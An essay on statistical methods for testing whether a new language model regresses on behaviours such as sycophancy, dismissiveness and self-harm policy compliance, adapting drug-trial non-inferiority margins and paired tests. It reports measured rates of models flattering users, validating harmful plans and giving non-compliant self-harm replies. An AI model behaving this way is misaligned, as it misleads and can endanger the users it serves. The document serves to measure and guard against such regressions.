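With a threshold, the grader scores each reply for dismissiveness from 1 to 10, and the developer counts the replies that score at least 7. The result is a rate, so people can picture a 2-percentage-point margin as two more dismissive replies in every hundred. But the threshold discards information. A reply whose score rises from 2 to 6 has become much more dismissive, yet the count stays the same. If scores follow a bell curve and an update shifts the whole curve slightly, a test with the threshold at the midpoint needs about 1.6 times as many prompts as a test of the average. If the threshold catches only the worst 5% of replies, the test needs about 4.5 times as many.

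An average uses all the scores but can hide a small number of very bad replies. Suppose 970 of 1,000 replies become 0.1 points less dismissive and 30 become 3 points more dismissive. The average improves slightly. If those 30 replies all cross the threshold and no others do, the rate of dismissive replies rises by 3 percentage points and the candidate fails.

Anthropic compares average scores. For Claude Sonnet 5, it ran about 2,900 sessions in which one model probed Sonnet 5 in simulated situations and another scored the results on several dozen traits. Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but it was no warmer and slightly more of a "wet blanket", meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Anthropic thinks the drop in sycophancy and the worse tone may be linked, and some pilot users also found the model cooler. A single scale from cold to gushing would be a poor way to test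 for this, because the average might not move if half of the replies became colder and half more gushing.

Setting a margin for these averages is also hard. The scoring model rated every session on every trait, including traits that had little chance of appearing, and Anthropic says the absolute values are often difficult to interpret. Irrelevant sessions can dilute a regression. If flattery could arise in only one session in ten, a 1-point increase in those sessions would raise the average by 0.1. ICH raises a similar concern about non-inferiority trials, where two groups can look alike because many patients in both have stopped taking their assigned drug.

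In a paired preference test, a grader sees both models' replies to the same prompt, in random order, and picks the more dismissive one. Graders often find this easier than assigning a score, and it can reveal a small but consistent change. However, it does not measure the size of the change, so a candidate that is slightly more dismissive on 60% of prompts and much less dismissive on the other 40% would be rated the more dismissive model. Graders also need to be asked specifically about dismissiveness, because if they choose the reply they like better, the test may reward flattery, as OpenAI's A/B test did in April 2025.

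A threshold rate is probably the best basis for a gate, with the average as an early warning of smaller shifts. A developer could also sort replies into several ordered grades, which keeps more information but requires a different kind of comparison.

### Hard prompts and ordinary use

Developers often test on deliberately difficult prompts because a good model rarely fails on ordinary ones. OpenAI builds its hard sets partly from cases that earlier models handled badly. If such prompts make up 1% of traffic and nothing else causes a failure, a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 7% on the hard set is a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% in use. A 2-point margin on the hard set is then equivalent to a 0.02-point margin across all traffic. For one test of gender bias, OpenAI divides the result by 10 because it chose prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. A more careful conversion would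 require data on how common each kind of prompt is.

A test set built from old failures can also make a candidate look better than it is. Suppose the current model and the candidate are each sycophantic on 500 of the same 10,000 prompts, but have only 100 of those failures in common. If the developer builds its test from the current model's 500 failures, the current model fails on all 500 prompts and the candidate on 100. The candidate looks five times better, although the two models are equally sycophantic, and the test misses the 400 prompts on which the candidate regressed.

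To check whether new training had reduced sycophancy, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The improvement may well be real, especially as the earlier replies made it harder for the new model to change course, but part of it could come from choosing conversations in which earlier models had failed. A developer can reduce this bias by choosing prompts by topic or by including failures from both models.

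The alternative is to use ordinary traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymized conversations broadly representative of recent use, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and graded the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation per 2,150 replies. OpenAI described this as a pilot and used it mainly to check for large regressions. The estimate is limited because traffic changes over time. The older model had also written all the earlier replies in each conversation, so the test could not show how the conversation would have developed with the new model.

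Multi-turn simulations fill that gap. A second model plays the user and responds to whatever the model under test says, so small concessions can build on one another. The simulated user can also push back, which matters because Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. A fair comparison of two models covers every conversation that began from the same scenarios. It should not be limited to those with pushback, because a franker candidate may provoke more pushback, and the two groups would then contain different conversations.

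The failure rate also depends on whether the unit is a message or a conversation, and a person in crisis experiences the whole conversation. In simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI found that 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with its policy, down from 96.7% for the previous model. If each conversation had 10 messages from the model and failures were independent, the share of conversations with at least one failure would rise from about 29% to 65%. Failures probably cluster, so the real shares could be quite different.

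OpenAI found no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy with its simulated-user test. Both results could be correct, since the simulated users were adversarial and most real users are not. But OpenAI gave no confidence interval for the real-user result, so we can't tell how large an increase that test could have ruled out. A developer running both kinds of test should decide in advance which one can block the release.

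## Choosing the margin

The same test result can fail with a margin of 2 percentage points and pass with a margin of 3, so a developer needs to justify its margin independently of the result. Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades, but their method starts from how much the established drug benefits patients, and that starting point fits language models poorly.

### How the FDA derives a margin

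Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, researchers derive a margin in two steps. The first is to estimate M1, the whole effect of the established drug compared with a placebo. A non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group, so they estimate this effect by pooling earlier trials that had one. M1 is typically the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the pooled effect, which makes it the smallest effect they can reasonably rely on. A new drug that is worse than the established one by less than M1 should still be better than a placebo.

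The next step is to choose M2, the largest part of that effect that patients can acceptably lose. If it is wrong to deny patients the drug's benefit by giving them a placebo, it is also wrong to give them a new drug that lacks most of that benefit. Choosing M2 is a clinical judgment, but M2 cannot exceed M1. In trials of heart drugs, researchers usually set M2 at half of M1. Antibiotics have much larger effects, and the margins in antibiotic trials are commonly 10 to 15 percentage points.

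The approval of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, shows both steps. In earlier trials, the older drug streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a lower limit of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. A new drug had to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points.

The trial, INJECT, enrolled 6,010 patients. After 35 days, 9.02% of the reteplase group and 9.53% of the streptokinase group had died, according to the American College of Cardiology's *International Joint Efficacy Comparison of Thrombolytics* (2010). The 90% interval for the difference ran from 1.74 points fewer deaths with reteplase to 0.73 points more. Since 0.73 is below the margin of 1.05, reteplase passed and the FDA approved it. It would also have passed with the stricter 95% interval, whose upper limit was about 0.97. *Randomised,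 double-blind comparison of reteplase* (Wilcox, 1995) reports that the investigators' own goal was a death rate "within 1%" of streptokinase's, so both margins allowed about one extra death per 100 patients.

Drug companies' statisticians objected to M2 when the FDA proposed it in 2010. EFSPI, a European federation of these statisticians, argued in *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"* that M1 should be enough, because a drug that beats a placebo directly does not also have to keep half of another drug's benefit. It added that M2 is subjective, so companies with different advisers would arrive at different margins. The FDA kept M2, and Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that the final version did not define it more precisely.

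The dispute is about the purpose of the trial. M1 is enough if the trial only has to show that a drug works. If it also has to protect patients from a worse drug, someone must decide how much worse is too much, however subjective that decision is. A developer replacing one language model with another always has to make this kind of decision.

### Synthesis and constancy

The method used for reteplase is called the fixed-margin method because researchers use the historical data to set a single number, the margin, before the trial begins. In the alternative, the synthesis method, researchers fix only the share of the old drug's effect that the new drug must keep, then combine the historical estimate and the new trial's result in one calculation.

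The synthesis and fixed-margin methods differ in how they combine the standard error of the historical estimate, SE_H, with that of the new trial, SE_N. To test whether the new drug beats a placebo, the synthesis method uses √(SE_H² + SE_N²), the usual formula for combining independent estimates. The fixed-margin method is equivalent to using SE_H + SE_N, which is always larger. In a worked example from the EMA, the two standard errors are 1.53 and 3.06, and the combined figure is 3.42 by synthesis and 4.59 by fixed margin. Synthesis therefore needs fewer patients, but it gives no margin in advance that a doctor could judge acceptable or not. The FDA prefers the fixed-margin method for M1 and accepts synthesis for M2.

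Both methods rely on the constancy assumption, which is that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. This can fail even if the drug has not changed. For example, ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure in trials that added them to diuretics and often digoxin. Patients now also take beta blockers and spironolactone, and the FDA says nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still have that effect when added to those drugs. If the effect is now smaller than the margin, a useless new drug could pass. Researchers can lower M1 to allow for this uncertainty, but the FDA wants specific reasons and advises against halving M1 automatically.

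The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (October 2025) accepts the same two methods for showing that a drug beats a placebo. It is stricter about claims that a drug is not unacceptably worse than another. Such claims need a clinical justification, and keeping a certain fraction of the old drug's effect does not count as one, because when that effect is large, losing much of it may be unacceptable for patients. For side effects, the margin should be based on an acceptable increase in risk. The public consultation closed on May 31, 2026, and the agency's web page still listed the guideline as a draft in August.

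### A withdrawn model in place of a placebo

To apply the method to language models, a developer needs a substitute for the placebo. Suppose a company once released a model that was sycophantic in 17% of replies, withdrew it, and now runs one that is sycophantic in 5%. It tested each on about 450 prompts, so the difference of 12 points has a confidence interval from 8 to 16. M1 is the lower end of that interval, 8 points. If the company wants to keep three quarters of that improvement, it can lose at most a quarter of it, so the margin is 2 points.

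If the company tests the candidate and the current model on 4,000 prompts each, the candidate can pass with an observed rise of up to about 1.0 point under a fixed margin of 2 points. Under the synthesis method, with the same requirement to preserve three quarters of the effect, it can pass with a rise of up to about 1.6 points.

Constancy is less of a problem for a developer than for a drug company. The 12-point difference depends on the prompts, the grader and the system prompt, and any of these may have changed since the developer measured it. But if the developer still has the withdrawn model, it can run the withdrawn, current and new models on today's prompts. The EMA considers a trial with the new drug, the established drug and a placebo scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. A developer doesn't face that objection, because the withdrawn model's replies to stored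 prompts never reach a user.

The analogy has a more serious flaw. A placebo represents no treatment, so a drug that beats it does some good. The company already found the withdrawn model unacceptable, so a candidate could beat it and still be unacceptable. A candidate that was sycophantic in 12% of replies would be 7 points worse than the current model. That is less than M1, so the candidate would count as better than the withdrawn model, even though it would be sycophantic more than twice as often as the current one.

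The historical data also make the 2-point margin look more objective than it is. A company with a worse history gets a looser limit. If the withdrawn model had been sycophantic in 45% of replies, M1 would be about 35 points and the margin almost 9. If the old test had used 4,500 prompts per model instead of 450, M1 would rise from 8 points to 10.7 and the margin from 2 to 2.7, although nothing would have changed for users. And if the company decided to keep half of the improvement instead of three quarters, the original margin would double to 4 points.

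Comparing the current model with an older one can set an upper limit on the margin. Nettiksimmons's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, which discusses website tests at the clothing company Stitch Fix, says the margin should be smaller than the gain the current version made over the one before it. Suppose the last update cut sycophancy from 7% to 5%. With a 2-point margin, the next update could pass even if it raised the true rate to just under 7%, which would undo nearly all of that improvement.

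### Harm, noticeability and noise

The most direct basis for a margin is the harm the extra bad replies would do. If a product handles 100 million relevant conversations a week, with one graded reply in each, a rise of 2 percentage points in the sycophancy rate means 2 million more sycophantic replies every week. The developer can also start from the largest weekly increase it could defend. If that is 200,000 replies, the margin is 0.2 percentage points.

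Whether that number is tolerable depends on what the replies do. It may be tolerable for two million people to hear that their poem is better than it is. If the replies instead validate harmful plans, and one in 10,000 leads someone to stop a treatment they need, the same rise would lead 200 people a week to stop treatment. Different kinds of sycophancy therefore need different margins, which is another reason not to merge them into one rate.

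A limit on total harm can leave each user of a small product at much greater risk. If the product has 1 million conversations a week, a limit of 200,000 extra bad replies a week would allow the rate of bad replies to rise by 20 percentage points. A developer can avoid this by also limiting the increase in risk per conversation, whatever the product's size.

Another possible basis for the margin is the smallest change that people notice. This works reasonably well for tone, because a colder reply that nobody experiences as colder probably does little damage, but it works badly for sycophancy. Someone who has 20 relevant conversations a month would get an average of one sycophantic reply at a 5% rate and 1.4 at a 7% rate, and could hardly notice the difference. People may also enjoy the flattery, as users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to in April 2025. Experts who know what to look for are better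 judges, but even they would struggle to tell 5 sycophantic replies in 100 from 7.

In medicine, the minimal clinically important difference is the smallest difference that matters. The EMA warns against using it as the margin, because a loss that is supposed to be irrelevant should be smaller than that. By the same reasoning, the margin for a model update should be smaller than a change testers reliably notice. If they reliably notice a 3-point rise in dismissive replies, the margin should be below 3 points.

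Run-to-run variation in the current model's score is also a poor basis for the margin, because it depends mostly on the size of the test. With a true rate of 5% and 1,000 fresh prompts in each run, two runs of the same model will differ by less than about 1.9 points 95% of the time, which is close to the 2-point margin. The corresponding figure is about 6 points with 100 prompts and 0.6 points with 10,000. Developers who run the smallest tests would therefore get the loosest margins.

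The amount of noise in the scores helps determine how many prompts to run. Some noise also sets a practical lower limit on the margin, because running more prompts will not remove it. For example, if the same replies score a point higher whenever the company updates its grading model, the company cannot test a half-point margin until it uses the same version of the grader for both models.

### Small samples and wide margins

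If the current model's sycophancy rate is 5% and each model is tested on 1,000 prompts, raising the margin from 2 points to 3 increases an equally good candidate's chance of passing from about 54% to about 87%. The chance rises because the developer has agreed to accept a sycophancy rate of almost 8%, and the test is no better at telling good candidates from bad ones.

A small sample is a reason to collect more data or report an inconclusive result, but it does not change how much flattery users should put up with. If small samples justified wider margins, a developer could loosen the standard by cutting its testing budget.

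The FDA and the EMA differ on whether practicality should influence the margin. The FDA allows it to influence M2, and says that heart drug trials rarely require a new drug to keep more than half of the old one's effect, because requiring more would usually make the trials too large to run. The EMA says it is not good practice to pick an "arbitrary achievable margin" when no feasible trial could rule out a loss that matters. In that case, researchers should admit that they cannot show what they hoped to show.

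The FDA's position is understandable when the alternative is no trial of a drug that patients may need. It is much harder to defend for a language model, because a developer can usually get another thousand prompts more easily than a hospital can recruit another thousand heart attack patients. If expert grading makes a large test too expensive, the developer can still release the candidate but should say that it is doing so without evidence of non-inferiority.

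### Absolute, relative and odds-ratio margins

If the current rate of sycophantic replies is 5%, an absolute margin of 2 percentage points sets a limit of 7%. The same limit can be expressed as a relative margin of 1.4 times the current rate, or as an odds ratio of about 1.43. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the odds of a sycophantic reply are about 0.053 at 5% and 0.075 at 7%. The three margins give different limits when the current rate is not 5%.

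| Current rate | Limit at +2 points | Limit at 1.4 times the rate | Limit at an odds ratio of 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 28% | 26.3% |
| 5% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.14% | 0.143% |

At a current rate of 0.1%, the absolute margin gives almost no protection. It allows bad replies to become nearly 21 times as common, rising from 1,000 per million to nearly 21,000, while the relative margin limits them to 1,400. But a relative margin can be loose when the current model already behaves badly. At a current rate of 20%, it allows 80,000 more bad replies per million, while the absolute margin allows 20,000.

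Another weakness of relative margins is that they depend on whether the developer counts bad replies or good ones. When sycophantic replies rise from 5% to 7%, they become 40% more common, while acceptable replies fall from 95% to 93%, a relative drop of about 2%. Under a rule allowing "a 5% relative loss", this candidate would fail on bad replies and pass on good ones. The odds ratio avoids this problem because switching from bad replies to good ones only inverts it, from 1.43 to 0.70. However, few people understand odds ratios intuitively, so it is hard to ask users or doctors which one they would accept. When bad replies are rare, the odds ratio is also nearly the same as a relative margin on bad replies.

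In medicine, the choice between an absolute and a relative margin often depends on which measure of a drug's effect stays constant across trials. The death rate among heart attack patients on placebo fell over successive streptokinase trials, so the same proportional benefit would have saved fewer lives per 100 patients. The FDA therefore moved to a relative margin for the next drug of this kind, tenecteplase. Earlier trials suggested that the established drug, alteplase, cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. A drug that kept half of this 0.22 reduction would cut the risk to 0.89 times the placebo risk, so the largest acceptable ratio of the death rate on tenecteplase to that on alteplase was 0.89/0.78, or 1.14. The upper confidence limit for this ratio in the tenecteplase trial was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

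Ratios multiply, so half of a ratio margin is its square root. Half of 1.28 is therefore 1.13, a correction EFSPI made to the FDA's 2010 draft. The FDA's final guidance applies the square root to ximelagatran, a blood thinner tested against warfarin. Pooled trials showed that going without warfarin multiplied the risk of stroke and similar events by at least 1.898. This was M1, and its square root gave an M2 of 1.378. The observed ratio for ximelagatran was 1.39, with an upper limit of 2.12. Because that limit was above even M1, the trial had not shown that the drug was better than nothing.

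A developer that tests behaviors with very different rates could apply both an absolute and a relative margin and use whichever is stricter. With limits of 2 points and 1.4 times the current rate, a behavior at 20% could rise to 22% and one at 0.1% could rise to 0.14%. The absolute limit holds down the total number of bad replies, and the relative limit protects progress on rare behaviors, though the rare ones require a much larger test.

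### Margins of zero

A margin of zero turns the non-inferiority test into a superiority test, which a candidate exactly as good as the current model would pass only 2.5% of the time. A developer who chose zero because any increase in a behavior seemed wrong would therefore block nearly every update that left the behavior unchanged.

A looser rule is to block any candidate with a higher observed rate than the current model. An equally good candidate would then fail about half the time. With 1,000 prompts per model, a candidate that was truly 1 point worse would still pass about 16% of the time.

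EFSPI asked the FDA whether M2 would have to be zero when the outcome is death. The FDA's final guidance calls for stricter margins when an outcome is irreversible, but its own example of reteplase allowed a possible increase of 1.05 percentage points in the death rate. A zero margin would have kept out any drug that only matched streptokinase on deaths, even if it was easier to give or had fewer side effects.

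A zero margin makes sense when the current model is unacceptable. If that model validates harmful plans in 10% of the conversations where users propose them, showing that the candidate is no worse is not enough, and the developer should require an improvement. The developer could also set a fixed ceiling, such as 3%, that a candidate must meet however the current model performs.

### Who sets the margin, and when

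A drug company proposes its margin, but a regulator can reject it. An AI developer has no such check unless it creates one, and the people who trained the candidate should not be the ones to decide how much worse it may be. Schumi and Wittes describe asking doctors or patients how much benefit they would give up for a treatment's other advantages, though they doubt that regulators would accept such opinions alone. The EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where evidence is limited. A developer could ask doctors about replies on medication and teachers about feedback on essays. It would need to show them real examples and the expected number of extra bad replies, because people will find it hard to judge a margin of 2 percentage points in the abstract.

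Those people will also have to decide whether to allow a wider margin for a model that is better in other ways. If a candidate is much better at coding, some extra flattery may seem acceptable. The FDA allows a larger M2 for a drug with an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The EMA does not let researchers widen the margin for an advantage they only expect. It prefers that they demonstrate the advantage and weigh it against the loss when they judge the drug as a whole. The EMA's approach is safer for a developer because every team expects its own update to be an improvement, and deciding on the trade-off separately leaves a record of the decision.

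Whoever chooses the margin should do so before seeing any results for the candidate. A team that already knows the upper limit is 2.5 points can easily find arguments for a margin of 3, and some of them may be sound. The EMA strongly discourages changing the margin later because researchers can rarely prove that the data did not influence the change. Alongside the rest of the estimand, the developer should record the margin, the reasons for it, and whether it is absolute or relative. The developer can revise the margin for the next update, but not for one it has already tested.

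The FDA allows some flexibility with M2. If a new drug had to keep 50% of the old one's effect and the trial could only show that it kept at least 48%, the FDA might still accept it, because meeting M1 separately shows that the drug works. A developer whose margin is based on harm to users has no separate check like M1, so it has less reason to accept a near miss.

It is not clear whether any AI developer publishes margins for behavioral regressions. OpenAI's 2025 post-mortem gave no figure, and its recent system cards judge some regressions by statistical significance instead. Margins fixed in advance appear in research papers such as *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. This evidence comes from a few documents, not a systematic search of developers' system cards and safety policies, so a published margin for sycophancy, hallucination or tone may exist elsewhere. Developers may also use unpublished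 margins internally.

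## Sample size and paired comparison of two models

After fixing its margin, a developer has to decide how many replies to collect. With 1,000 replies per model, as in the earlier example, an equally good candidate has only a 54% chance of passing. The developer can raise this chance by collecting more replies or by giving both models the same prompts.

### The formula for two separate samples

Suppose each model answers its own random sample of n prompts. Let p₁ be the current model's true rate, p₂ the candidate's, d the difference p₂ − p₁, and M the margin, all as decimals. Medical researchers use a standard formula, which appears for example in *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China*:

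n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (M − d)²

Here z_α is 1.96, which limits false passes to 2.5%, and z_β is 1.28 if the developer wants 90% power or 0.84 for 80%. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two samples, and M − d is the distance between the true difference and the margin.

If both models have a true rate of 5%, the bracketed term is 0.095. For 90% power, (1.96 + 1.28)² is about 10.5, so a 2-point margin requires 10.5 × 0.095 / 0.02², or about 2,500 replies per model. For 80% power, it requires about 1,900. A 1-point margin at 90% power requires about 10,000 replies per model, because halving the distance to the margin quadruples the sample size. The formula becomes unreliable as rates approach zero, so behaviors that occur in less than 1% of replies need other methods.

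These figures assume that the candidate is exactly as good as the current model. The table shows what happens if it is not.

| True d (points) | Chance of passing with 2,500 replies per model | Replies per model for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | Over 99% | 1,000 |
| −0.5 | 99% | 1,500 |
| 0 | 90% | 2,500 |
| +0.5 | 66% | 4,600 |
| +1.0 | 34% | 10,900 |
| +1.5 | 11% | 45,500 |

Planning for an improvement makes the required sample look much smaller, and drug researchers sometimes do this. *artbin* (Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the calculation for STREAM, a trial of a shorter treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. The planners expected the shorter treatment to succeed in 75% of patients and the longer one in 70%, and with a margin of 10 percentage points they needed 399 patients. If they had assumed that both treatments would succeed in 70%, the same method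 would have given about 930.

STREAM showed non-inferiority, but it estimated that the shorter treatment was 1 percentage point less effective, not 5 points more effective as assumed in planning. A developer who bases the sample size on an improvement that doesn't appear could easily get an inconclusive result. It is safer to base it on the largest loss the developer would accept in a released model. If that is half a point, the test needs 4,600 replies per model.

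### Giving both models the same prompts

Most drug trials compare separate groups because the first drug a patient takes can affect their response to the second. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes one exception, a stroke study in which each patient had a ward round by video and another at the bedside on the same day. The study needed 507 patients for 80% power. In simulations with no correlation between a patient's two assessments, power with 507 patients was only 63%.

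A developer can always give both models the same prompts, because prompts can be stored and reused and a model keeps no memory of having answered them. Suppose both models answer 1,000 prompts, and the totals are again 50 sycophantic replies from the current model and 55 from the candidate.

| | Candidate sycophantic | Candidate not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Current model sycophantic** | 30 | 20 |
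| **Current model not sycophantic** | 25 | 925 |

On 955 prompts the two models behave alike, so those prompts add nothing to the difference. All the information about which model is worse comes from the 45 discordant pairs, the prompts on which only one model is sycophantic. If b is the number on which only the candidate is sycophantic and c the number on which only the current model is, then

observed d = (b − c)/n

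standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The observed d is still 0.5 points, but its standard error falls from 1.0 to about 0.67 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.8 points, so the candidate passes with a 2-point margin. With separate samples, the same totals gave an upper limit of 2.5 points, and the candidate failed.

To plan a paired test, the developer replaces the term in square brackets in the formula with the expected share of discordant prompts. If the models are equally sycophantic and 4% of prompts are discordant, the test needs 10.5 × 0.04 / 0.02², or about 1,050 prompts. Each model answers all of them, for a total of 2,100 replies instead of 5,000.

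The saving depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. If the candidate's failures were independent of the current model's, 9.5% of prompts would be discordant and the test would need about 2,500 prompts, the same as without pairing. If the failures never overlapped, it would need about 2,600. Pairing therefore requires few extra prompts even when it doesn't help, but the developer needs a pilot run to find out how many it will save.

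### Paired tests with a margin

The McNemar test shows only whether d differs from zero. If d is zero, a discordant prompt is equally likely to favor either model, so the test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose b is 30 and c is 20. The McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.20 whether those 50 discordant pairs came from 1,000 prompts or 10,000. But with 1,000 prompts, the observed rise is 1 point and the upper confidence limit is about 2.4 points, so the candidate fails a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. With 10,000 prompts, the rise is 0.1 points and the upper limit is about 0.24, so it passes easily.

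Replacing the 50:50 split with another fixed split would not solve this, because the split that corresponds to a true rise of 2 points depends on how many prompts are discordant. With 4% discordant, 75% of those prompts go against the candidate, but with 9.5% discordant, only about 61% do.

Tango's score interval deals with a margin directly. For each possible difference θ, it compares the observed result with what one would expect if θ were the true difference:

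T(θ) = (b − c − nθ) / √(n(2q + θ(1 − θ)))

Here q is the best estimate of how often only the current model shows the behavior, assuming the true difference is θ. The 95% interval contains every θ for which T(θ) lies between −1.96 and 1.96. In the example with 25 and 20 discordant pairs, this interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.9 points, so the candidate still passes. Nam's test gives the same decisions, and with a margin of zero it reduces to the McNemar test, as Hengelbrock and colleagues explain. Liu and colleagues proposed closely related tests in 2002.

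The score method requires somewhat more prompts than the simple formula because it calculates chance variation assuming the candidate is worse by the full margin. In the example with 4% discordant prompts, it requires about 1,170 prompts instead of 1,050.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, for example, compares a small model with a larger one that had been compressed much more heavily. Of 542 tasks, the small model alone solved 48 and the larger one alone solved 45. The McNemar p-value was 0.836, but the 90% interval extended to the small model being 2.4 points worse. The small model therefore met the study's 3-point margin but would have missed a 2-point one. The margin was chosen after the data had been seen, which limits its value as evidence.

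### Repeated replies and similar prompts

All of these calculations treat the prompts as independent, but in many test sets they aren't. For example, a developer might write one template, "I'm quitting my job to become a…", and fill in ten occupations. Each model will probably respond similarly to all ten, so those prompts provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The same problem arises with several messages from one conversation.

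The design effect measures how much larger the sample has to be as a result:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of prompts per template. For a paired test, ρ is the correlation between the differences in the two models' results on prompts from the same template. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. This increases the sample the paired test needs from 1,050 prompts in 105 templates to about 2,000 prompts in 200 templates.

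Adding more prompts to the same 105 templates would help much less. Ten prompts per template give about as much information as 550 independent prompts, and 100 per template give about as much as 960. The equivalent number can't exceed 1,050, however many prompts the developer writes per template.

A developer who ignores the clustering will also let through too many bad candidates. With a design effect of 1.9, the true standard error is 1.38 times the calculated one, so a candidate that is worse by exactly the margin would pass about 8% of the time instead of 2.5%.

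The remedy is to treat the template as the unit. The developer adds up the differences within each template and calculates the standard error from how much those totals vary. *Beyond Point Estimates* develops a general version of this method and tests it in simulations with 50 to 200 clusters of 100 to 300 observations. When all observations in a cluster had a correlation of 0.8, probably far higher than in most prompt sets, ordinary 95% intervals often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. Intervals that allowed for clustering did so about 91% to 95% of the time, falling short of 95% mostly in the simulations with 50 clusters.

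Several replies to the same prompt also form a cluster. Averaging them reduces the chance variation in a model's replies, but not the variation between prompts. Suppose that each source accounts for half of the variation in the example with 4% discordant prompts. Collecting 10 replies per prompt from each model would then cut the number of prompts from 1,050 to about 580, but raise the number of replies per model from 1,050 to 5,800. Collecting repeated replies makes sense if good prompts are scarce, for example because doctors have to write them. Otherwise it is better to spend the budget on new prompts.

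### Detecting a loss and ruling one out

Pairing can reveal small losses. In the Llama 3.3 70B comparison described earlier, Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used a one-sided McNemar test to detect a loss of about 0.3 points (p = 0.025). Only the original model was right on 453 questions, and only the modified version was right on 395.

The test could detect such a small loss because the models agreed on almost 96% of the 20,282 questions. Without pairing, the standard error would have been about 0.49 points instead of 0.14, and matching the paired test's precision would have required nearly 12 times as many questions. Even with pairing, a loss of 0.3 points was near the limit of what the test could detect. The researchers flagged a model if any of three tests gave a p-value below 0.05, and in this case one of the three did not reach that threshold.

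Discordant pairs can occur without a regression. In two runs of the same Llama 3.1 8B model with random sampling turned off, rounding differences still changed the result on 1.3% of questions. The changes went in both directions almost equally, and the test correctly found no loss. Retraining a chat model will probably produce far more discordant pairs than a rerun or light compression, and so give a less precise estimate from the same number of prompts.

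Their published counts include all four combinations of whether a loss is detected and whether a loss larger than the margin is ruled out. The table applies a 1-point margin to four of their comparisons. The last row uses a single benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

| Compressed model | Questions | Accuracy loss, with 95% interval (points) | Loss detected? | 1-point loss ruled out? |
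|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, w8a8 | 25,282 | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.4) | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B, w8a8 | 20,282 | 0.6 (0.3 to 0.9) | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KV-FP8 | 25,282 | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8 | 541 | 0.9 (−1.9 to 3.7) | No | No |

The first and last models both show no significant loss, but only the first has good evidence behind it. Medical researchers have often confused the two cases. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s in which researchers investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for superiority had found no significant difference.

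Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions on which the two models are unlikely to differ, since these add to the cost of testing but don't help detect a difference. They ran the original model 10 times on a large benchmark, and its score never changed on almost half of the questions. After they removed those questions, 1,662 of the 1,864 discordant pairs remained for one compressed version of the model.

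Dropping prompts this way is sensible when looking for a loss but risky when trying to rule one out. The 202 missing pairs are 1.7% of the full benchmark, so if nearly all of them went against the compressed version, the shorter test would miss a loss of almost 1.7 points. In a sycophancy test, the dropped prompts could include the ones where only the candidate has started to flatter people. Dropping prompts also changes what the margin means, just as testing only on hard prompts does.

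### Labeling only the disagreements

Running two models on another thousand prompts is cheap, but having experts judge the results may not be. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents DISCERN, a method that reduces the number of judgments needed. It applies to tasks where the score depends only on the model's answer and the correct one, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. If both models give the same answer, they get the same score, so people don't need to label that prompt to compare them. In a paired test with 1,050 prompts and 4% disagreement, people would have to label only about 42 prompts.

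DISCERN first runs both models on unlabeled traffic and tracks how often they disagree. The candidate's error rate cannot exceed the current model's by more than the disagreement rate. If the upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate is below the margin, the candidate passes and no labels are needed.

Otherwise, DISCERN selects some of the disagreements at random for labeling and gives each one extra weight to represent those it left out. It then keeps updating an interval for d. The candidate passes once the upper limit falls below the margin, and DISCERN raises an alarm once the lower limit rises above zero. Unlike an ordinary 95% interval, this interval remains valid however often the developer checks it.

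An update that is half a point worse, tested with a 1-point margin, could correctly be found either worse than the current model or non-inferior to it, depending on which confidence limit crosses its threshold first. A developer willing to accept small losses should therefore not treat every alarm as a reason to block the candidate.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models, mostly small classifiers, replaying many of them several times. With a 1-point margin, 56% of the tests on acceptable updates required no labels. In the 163 tests where the models' outputs differed too often to skip labeling, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labeling every prompt. In the main set of 4,290 tests, the interval excluded the true difference once, although the design allowed this in up to 5% of tests. DISCERN detected 651 of 660 regressions of at least 2 points and raised no false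 alarms in 2,406 tests of updates that were no worse.

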